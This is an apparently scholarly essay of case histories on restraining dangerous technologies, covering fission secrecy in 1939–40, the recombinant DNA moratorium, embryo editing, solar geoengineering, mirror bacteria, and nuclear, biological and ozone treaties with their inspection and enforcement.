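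## Case histories of voluntary restraint in physics, biology and climate engineering

Early in 1939, no authority could stop a physicist from publishing an experiment on uranium. Chemists in Berlin had just reported that a neutron can split a uranium atom. The obvious next step was to test whether the splitting atom released more neutrons, and laboratories in several countries could do it. If it did, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb.

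### Fission research, 1939–40

The historian Weart writes in Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard alone had been concentrating on nuclear energy and secrecy for over five years. Szilard had patented the chain reaction and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty. A patent usually makes an invention more public, as Grace points out in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, but the Admiralty could keep this one secret.

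On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was well placed to test whether fission released neutrons. He later recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately, and to publish nothing if neutrons appeared. He called the letter a precaution and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

By mid-March three teams had found the neutrons: Joliot-Curie's in Paris and two at Columbia University in New York, one led by Szilard and Walter Zinn and one by Enrico Fermi. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, gives the yield as about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller did not. Fermi said this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. Bostrom and his co-authors later recommended the same course, complying in action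 while keeping one's own opinion.

The Paris group had no part in that vote and had already sent its result to *Nature*, which printed it on 18 March. The Columbia physicists asked their own journal to delay their papers and cabled Paris to propose that everyone withhold further results. Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported related work from another laboratory. He also had the usual scientist's reason to publish quickly, since he and his wife Irène had narrowly missed discovering the neutron a few years earlier and had no assurance that every rival would stay silent.

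In April the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the Columbia teams allowed their own papers to be published. Two days after the French estimate appeared, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the prospect of a nuclear explosive. Withholding the estimate might have delayed such letters, but probably not for long, since the experiment was cheap enough that Szilard had paid for his with borrowed money.

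A second attempt in 1940, after war had begun, was more successful. The physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee through the National Research Council, and American journal editors sent it papers on fission. Authors still complied voluntarily. A journal could record the date it received a paper and print it after the war, so a physicist who stayed silent could still prove who had been first. This removed much of the Paris group's reason for refusing.

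The committee came too late to stop one important paper, on the first element heavier than uranium, which appeared in June 1940 and drew a protest from Britain. But Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to withhold his measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite would not work, and the German project came to depend on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered. Secrecy also backfired in a way Szilard had not foreseen. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

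The second attempt to withhold publication kept a few results from Germany for a time. It did not hold back the technology, because the physicists who stopped publishing went on to build the atomic bomb.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

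In April 1974, Berg and seven other scientists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and drafted an open letter to the world's biologists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter, published in *Science* that July, asked scientists to put off only two kinds of gene-splicing experiment: those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that would insert DNA from tumour viruses.

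Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". It also calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, which overlooks the voluntary restraint of physicists in 1940.

The field was small enough for voluntary restraint to work. The technique was only a few years old, as Grace notes in a case study, and its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, signed the letter. Anyone who ignored the letter would have defied most of the people who reviewed their papers and grant applications. Academics had little to gain from a secret experiment, because their reward came from publishing. Public money paid for most of the work, much of it from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States and the Medical Research Council in Britain, so two or three agencies could have punished a breach without any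 new law.

Researchers also gave up little by waiting. The letter promised an international conference, which met seven months later, in February 1975, at Asilomar in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and others. Some of them, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought the restrictions unnecessary. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if the safety measures matched the estimated danger. These measures ranged from ordinary laboratory benches to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded. A biologist who held back in 1974 could therefore expect to return to work soon, under rules that competitors would also have to follow.

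Restraint loosened once there was money to be made. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. When they realised this, they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a permitted carrier. Private companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, though most said they would.

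Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than the scientists who signed the letter had feared, so the moratorium is better evidence that scientists can pause research than that the pause prevented a disaster. According to *Distillations*, Berg said in a 1977 interview that the decision had been right for its time but that he was unsure whether he would make the same choice again. In a 2008 article for *Nature*, he was more confident about the method but warned that scientists at public institutions had to act early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

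### Edited embryos

Berg and David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, called for restraint again in March 2015. With the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and others, they published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged anyone from starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, had made such editing far easier, and any change to an embryo could pass to all its descendants. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

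Unlike the 1974 letter, this appeal set no date for a decision and named nobody to make it. Its supporters also could not reach everyone whose cooperation they needed, because many laboratories could edit an embryo and thousands of fertility clinics could implant one.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. He Jiankui had told several American scientists his plans beforehand. Some objected, but none stopped him or alerted the public. He had read the statements calling for restraint and believed his project satisfied them, which makes his case closer to the unilateralist's curse than to defiance. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Zimmer (2026)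 reports that nobody has independently examined the children, whom He Jiankui calls healthy.

He Jiankui was punished after the gene-edited babies were born, so his sentence could only deter others. Reints (2019) reported in *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* that eighteen scientists wanted governments to commit to a moratorium, since a professional norm had not been enough. No treaty followed. For several years no one else announced a similar birth, but this may be as much because of a lack of demand and technical difficulty as because of He's sentence.

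By 2025 investors had become interested in embryo editing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American start-ups that hoped to do it, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Two soon closed, which the Center for Genetics and Society attributes to money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics in March 2026 and promised to work only in the United States, under independent ethical oversight. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported in September that the company was testing its technology on cells and hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

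Preventive has said it will do enough research to establish safety before any pregnancy. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, denied a report, discussed on KQED, that executives had privately said they had found a couple willing to take part.

American law restrains these companies indirectly. Every year for about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to its spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos. Without the agency's permission, nobody can legally start such a pregnancy. The Broad Institute, which licenses newer and more precise editing tools, also forbids licensees to use them on the human germline, the cells that pass genes to descendants. This is a modern counterpart to Szilard's idea of restraining people through patents, though it binds only those who ask for a licence and work where a court would enforce it.

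A company can avoid both the rider and the licence by moving to another country. Undark reports that Preventive considered work in the United Arab Emirates and that a founder of Bootstrap Bio talked about running trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, another entrepreneur, Max Berry, said that with enough money a team abroad could probably implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. Three gene-therapy societies had estimated that research into the risks would take much more than a decade. *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (Flinn, 2025) covers the societies' proposal for a ten-year global moratorium, and *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated it in August 2026.

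The societies have a strong case that the medical need is limited. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by testing several embryos and choosing a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of nineteen disorders, cited by Undark, found that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass the disease to every embryo. The need is larger elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands of couples are in this position because of sickle cell disease. Still, the market is too small to repay investors, which is one reason to expect companies to move on to traits such as height and intelligence. Berry told the Berkeley audience that enhancement was the only real use.

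Meanwhile, the technical obstacle to editing human embryos is shrinking. In June 2026, a team at Columbia released a study of base editing, a method that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, in human embryos. The team called clinical use premature, Scientific American reports. Editing can still change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. If researchers solve that problem, the safety argument that most scientists have relied on since 2015 will weaken, and those scientists will have to decide whether they object for other reasons.

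Governments also agree less about heritable editing than the scientists' statements suggest. In 2025 South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on it from guidelines issued a year earlier. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national dialogue in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether to allow it.

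### Solar geoengineering

In solar geoengineering, the most cautious researchers stopped first. Scientists at Harvard planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of particles in the stratosphere, far too little to affect the climate, and measure how they behaved. The university appointed an independent advisory committee, and in 2021 the team proposed a first flight over northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them. The committee recommended postponing the flight, and it never took place. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

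In 2022 Luke Iseman, co-founder of a tiny American start-up called Make Sunsets, launched two balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide from Baja California in Mexico. He did not ask anyone's permission or monitor what happened to the gas. In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry said it would prohibit such experiments, citing the precautionary principle and complaining that the company had not given notice or obtained consent. The company moved its launches to the United States, where federal law required little more than a report to the weather agency. It pays for them by selling "Cooling Credits" (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

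Mexico applied the precautionary principle and had the power to enforce its decision at home, but the balloon launches moved elsewhere. The few grams of sulphur involved made no physical difference, but the two projects show how a demand for consent can favour the people least willing to seek it, since only Harvard had set up a committee that its critics could persuade. The public lost measurements it could have used to judge later proposals, with no reduction in the sulphur reaching the stratosphere.

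Stardust Solutions is a more serious venture. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, and by September 2026 it had raised $75 million, including a $60 million round led by the climate investor Lowercarbon Capital. The company is developing its own reflective particles and systems to release them from aircraft and monitor them. It says it is doing research, does not intend to deploy the technology itself, and wants governments as customers. It has hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek regulation and possibly federal contracts.

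Stardust plans to sell to governments, so it would not act unilaterally as Make Sunsets has, but it could make unilateral action easier for a customer. A government that would now need years to develop particles and aircraft could buy them instead, and investors expecting a return have reason to hope that one will. The Center for International Environmental Law argues that deployment would create winners and losers and raises the question of who should control the global temperature. Stardust answers that humanity may need an emergency brake and that it is better to have a safe, controlled one ready. Public funders are preparing for the same possibility. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on research into climate cooling, including a few small outdoor experiments.

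Researchers disagree about how many parties could cool the planet. *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner) considers whether private groups could do it with large numbers of small balloons. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate. The quantities of material needed support this finding. Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the earth by about half a degree for a year or two. Lasting cooling would require a fleet of aircraft flying for decades, and other states could see it and threaten the country that ran it. The free driver is therefore likely to be a state rather than a start-up. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly treat the technology as a source of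 strategic advantage, while rules lag behind.

Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, points out that any decision about using these particles would require good instruments, and argues that engineered particles could help to build them. This is a fair reply to those who would stop all experiments. It also shows why research is hard to separate from preparation, since the experimental flights would bring deployment closer.

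### Mirror bacteria

Biologists working on mirror bacteria have tried to hold back much earlier. Most of the molecules of life take one of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA is right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would take the opposite form.

In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and thirty-seven other scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect them either. If mirror bacteria could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical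 to their mirror images, they might spread unchecked through the environment. The scientists recommended that nobody try to make such bacteria and that funders not support the work, unless convincing evidence emerged that the danger was not real.

Several of the authors had a stake in the work. Adamala's laboratory had been working toward mirror cells and stopped. The sacrifice was modest, because the most promising applications, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, need only mirror molecules, which scientists remained free to make. A UNESCO bioethics committee has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells.

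"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take large investments and several technical advances. The restraint had therefore hardly been tested by 2026, because even a determined laboratory could not yet have built one. But it has moved the argument to a stage when funders can still refuse to pay for the work. Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is difficult. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror-image proteins, would be very useful for making drugs, and Ting Zhu's laboratory in China has been building some of its components. Such a ribosome would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. If scientists wait until the organism is nearly feasible, they will have to persuade more laboratories, all of them closer to building it.

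### Why some restraint held

The table compares the five cases. The entries are rough judgments, since nobody counted the capable laboratories at the time.

| Case | Who could act | Cost of acting | Visibility of a breach | Gain from going first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Low | Immediate, since the breach was a publication | Scientific credit, then military advantage | Failed within weeks |
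| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small group of laboratories | Low | High, since results were worth little unpublished | Scientific credit, only briefly delayed | Held until rules replaced it |
| Edited embryos | Many laboratories and clinics | Moderate | Low until a birth or an announcement | Fame, later profit | One known breach, with more possible |
| Solar geoengineering | Anyone for a balloon, large states for real cooling | Tiny for a balloon, billions of dollars a year for real cooling | Low for a balloon, high for a fleet | Publicity and sales now, climate control later | Harvard stopped, others continued |
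| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | High | Probably low in the early stages | Small beyond what mirror molecules offer | Untested |

The biologists had less to lose by waiting than Joliot-Curie did. A seven-month delay that applied equally to everyone, with a conference already planned, would hardly alter a career. Joliot-Curie was asked to wait in a private letter, with no date on which he could publish, and he might have lost credit for a historic discovery. The American arrangement of 1940 reduced that loss by recording when each paper arrived. Cost does not separate the successes from the failures, since recombinant DNA work was about as cheap as the fission experiments, and it was as tempting to an ambitious scientist.

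The number of capable parties also matters, but it depends on what counts as capability. In 1974 a handful of agencies could cut off funding to almost everyone able to do recombinant DNA research. By 2025 the embryo-editing company Preventive had raised money from Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and no public agency could withdraw it. This supports Berg's warning about corporate research and suggests that shared funders did more to secure restraint in 1974 than the signatories' good example.

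Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The recombinant DNA case met all of them, but its danger also turned out to be mostly imaginary. If a rival had gained a decisive weapon from gene splicing in 1974, the moratorium might have lasted no longer than Szilard's. Governments that needed restraint to withstand such pressure have usually turned to nuclear treaties and inspectors.

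### Technologies that nobody built

Histories of restraint tend to overrepresent failures, because failures make news and laboratories seldom announce that they considered a dangerous experiment and dropped it. If He Jiankui had abandoned his gene-editing project in 2017, few people would know his name, and nobody would cite his decision as evidence that scientists obey norms. Szilard's attempt to organize restraint is well known partly because he kept his letters.

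Two surveys have looked for overlooked cases of restraint. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, collects technologies that people had strong incentives to develop but did not pursue, or pursued far more slowly than they could have. Grace's examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) include human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against one group of streptococcus bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing about 500,000 people a year. Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that restraint has been more common than people assume, even for technologies with strategic value, and that technological progress looks inevitable partly because these cases are missing from the record.

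These surveys are a useful corrective, but they are also biased. Researchers who look for abandoned technologies will find many that people gave up because they were expensive, worked badly or had a better substitute, and supporters of restraint can easily claim these as successes. The streptococcus ban was not voluntary and may have led to many deaths, so it is evidence that regulators can stop a technology but not that they should. Some breaches are also as hard to see as the projects nobody began. He Jiankui chose to announce his experiment, but a clinic that secretly edited an embryo would appear in a survey as an example of restraint.

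Even a perfect count of how often developers refrain would not settle whether a technology will be built. Suppose twenty laboratories could each build something dangerous, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of refraining for a decade. On average, nineteen would refrain and one would not, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 per cent. Maas and Grace can therefore be right that people often give up tempting technologies, but a government facing twenty capable laboratories would be unwise to rely on such restraint.

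## Case histories of treaties, inspection and penalties

The bombing of Hiroshima ended the wartime secrecy about fission. In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but other countries had physicists who could build them, and no treaty forbade it. American officials had to decide whether an agreement could stop other countries from building bombs, and what should happen to a country that signed and then cheated.

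### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this period for lessons about later technologies, including AI. The most detailed American proposal came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. The committee doubted that inspectors could police nuclear industries run by rival governments, so it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and operate every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, with no immediate punishment.

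Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties to it. In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that punishment be as immediate and certain as possible for anyone who built a bomb, separated bomb material or seized one of the authority's plants. Each of the five great powers could veto its own punishment under the UN Charter, so Baruch insisted that the veto not apply to these penalties. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

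International ownership was also meant to make cheating obvious. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, the existence of one run by a country would be "an unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have to judge what it was for. The plan would have created the authority that most versions of the precautionary principle leave out.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of the plan's stages. The first was a survey of uranium that would reveal Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs in the meantime. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had two things to bargain with, its uranium and the state of its research, and would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Soviet officials also expected the United States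 and its allies to dominate the authority.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would consider how to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force (OSTI). Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, complained in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that this obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection".

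In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on documents from Stalin's archive to show that he had approved adding international inspection to the Soviet position that November, after an adviser warned that opposing all verification looked weak. But in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

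Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each probably enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. They think Stalin was unlikely to accept any control, while many American officials wanted to keep a weapon they expected to monopolise for years. The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than Baruch believed. Wallace and others pointed out at the time that the only serious penalty for a great power was war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission.

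Some Americans wanted to use the threat of force to impose international control of atomic energy before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. Truman's government never tried this. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the public was tired of war, that officials overestimated their lead, and that Soviet troops would probably have occupied much of Europe in response. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. Together the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, up from fewer than 20 in 1947.

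### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1947 the Soviet Union made another proposal. A scientist who had been an adviser at the time wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that it closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggested that early agreement on such a treaty might have slowed the arms race considerably. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, by which time five countries had tested nuclear weapons. It let those five keep their arsenals and required every other member to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

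The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combines inspection with export controls and access to civilian nuclear technology. Members without weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts with measurements, seals and cameras. The inspectors aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb is missing, which the agency defines as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In return, members may buy reactors and fuel for peaceful purposes. All members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without recognised weapons only if the IAEA can inspect what happens to it. If a member breaks its inspection agreement, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council.

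India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on a list of goods that members would sell only under safeguards. This made building a bomb slower and more expensive, even for countries that had never accepted the treaty.

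In March 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and Israel probably had untested weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

The treaty does not explain the whole difference. Kennedy was warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed, and many of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb enough to pay for one. Others relied on American protection, which the United States used as leverage. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a research reactor. Argentina and Brazil are closer to the case of two frightened developers. Each had a nuclear programme that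 worried the other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect both.

Supply controls work only if exporters can identify the suppliers. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. These fast-spinning machines separate out the uranium needed for a bomb. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of dealers, who had parts made in countries with weak export controls. In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya, and within months Libya had given up its programme and Khan had confessed on television. Intelligence agencies, not IAEA inspections in Libya, had uncovered the network. Pakistan, which had never signed the treaty, pardoned Khan and kept him under house arrest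 for about five years. In 2004 the Security Council ordered every state to control such exports, whether or not it had signed the treaty.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea replied that they were military and announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the country tested a bomb in October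 2006.

Detecting North Korea's breach early therefore did not stop it. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but that risked a war in which Seoul would have been exposed to North Korean artillery. Inspection still gave other countries a decade's warning and the basis for an eight-year freeze, which was a substantial delay.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. France and China joined only in 1984, and Israel stayed outside for decades, but the most serious breach was by a member, the Soviet Union, which was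 one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts.

In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Together with military laboratories, it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people to work on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. When the United States raised the matter the following year, Soviet officials blamed infected meat, an explanation some American scientists found plausible. Proof came mainly from insiders, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

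Nobody imposed a penalty. The American and British governments pressed the Soviet leadership privately and arranged visits to some of the laboratories, but Russia never opened its military sites.

Without inspections, the Soviet side also had no reassurance that the Americans were complying. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later emigrated to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were hiding a similar programme. He changed his mind only after touring their abandoned facilities in December 1991. At least some of the people behind the violation, like Rotblat in 1939, feared a rival whose work they had no means of checking, though others may have been happy to continue regardless of what the Americans did.

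Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would have been hard to design because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy a culture in hours. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general problem governments face in trying to limit a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

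### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases drift into the upper atmosphere, where they destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the preamble calls the limits "precautionary measures". Governments first planned to halve production, then decided to end it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

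Any country could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and kept making cheap CFCs while benefiting from the ozone layer that others paid to protect. Companies could also have moved their factories to non-member countries, as some embryo-editing companies have considered moving to permissive ones. To prevent this, members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to them. They also agreed to ban imports of non-members' goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt from these bans only if it showed that it complied with the treaty's limits.

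Suppose ten similar countries trade with one another. Each saves 5 a year by continuing to use CFCs, but loses 1 for each treaty member that restricts trade with it. When three countries have joined, a country outside loses 3 and saves 5, so it stays out. When six have joined, it loses 6 and still saves only 5, so it does better to join even if it cares nothing about ozone. The protocol took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the members' market was large enough from the start for the trade restrictions to give other countries a strong reason to join.

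Poorer countries had little reason to give up refrigeration for a problem richer countries had caused. The treaty gave them ten extra years, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The treaty was also fairly gentle with members that failed to comply. When Russia admitted in the mid-1990s that it would miss its deadline, the others restricted its exports of CFCs and arranged money to close the factories that made them. This approach suited a government that was short of cash, but it would do less to deter a manufacturer secretly breaking the rules.

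### Tracing the missing CFC-11

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found atmospheric evidence that some manufacturers were still making the gas. Reported production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk each year. Yet the decline in its atmospheric concentration slowed by about half after 2012.

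The average CFC-11 molecule lasts about 57 years in the atmosphere, so at the concentration of about 230 parts per trillion measured in the mid-2010s, some 4 parts per trillion should have disappeared each year. The concentration fell by only 1 part per trillion a year, so emissions must have been replacing about 3. A more careful calculation put emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–16, compared with 54,000 in 2002–12. The increase of 13,000 tonnes had an uncertainty of 5,000 either way, and changes in air circulation might have accounted for up to half of the increase.

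Montzka and colleagues then narrowed down the source. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 began to carry other industrial chemicals that come largely from eastern Asia. Leaks from demolished buildings could not easily explain the increase, because old foam would have had to release its gas about twice as fast as fifteen years earlier. The most likely explanation was new, unreported production.

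Stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to trace part of the increase to eastern China. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined the stations' measurements with wind models and found that the region emitted about 7 gigagrams a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The measurements could not identify the factories or industry responsible, but journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the Chinese authorities had recently closed some illegal plants.

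Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to about 52, close to their level before the increase. Eastern China's emissions fell to 5 gigagrams, about 10 below their average for 2014–17. No other country had imposed sanctions, and China did most of the enforcement itself. Publicity probably helped, but it may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, had begun to fall a year or two earlier, so some factories may have stopped making CFC-11 before the scientists published their findings.

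The detection system was also slow and incomplete. About five years passed between when emissions began to rise and when the rise was published, and no station was well placed to find the rest of the source. Chinese inspectors found far less production than the measurements implied. The illegal foam also holds between 90 and 725 gigagrams of CFC-11, which will leak out for decades. Still, damage to the ozone layer should be limited because production stopped without much further delay.

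### When inspection exposes too much

The ozone scientists could measure the air without entering a Chinese factory, but arms inspectors usually have to go inside the sites they check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom agree to limit weapons mainly because inspections that reveal enough to show a country is complying may also show an enemy how to attack it.

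In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and another watches. Let p be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The arming state would gain G from success, pay k to try, and lose a reward worth up to S if the deal collapsed. Ignoring the small effect of discounting over one period, the state can be expected to comply if

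(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ pG − k

Suppose p = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1. The deal holds if the chance of detection is at least one third. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that G = 100, the chance must be at least 89 per cent. Suppose also that inspections with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would expose so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The less valuable weapon can still be limited, since any chance of detection between 33 and 60 per cent will do, but no level of inspection satisfies both sides for the more valuable one.

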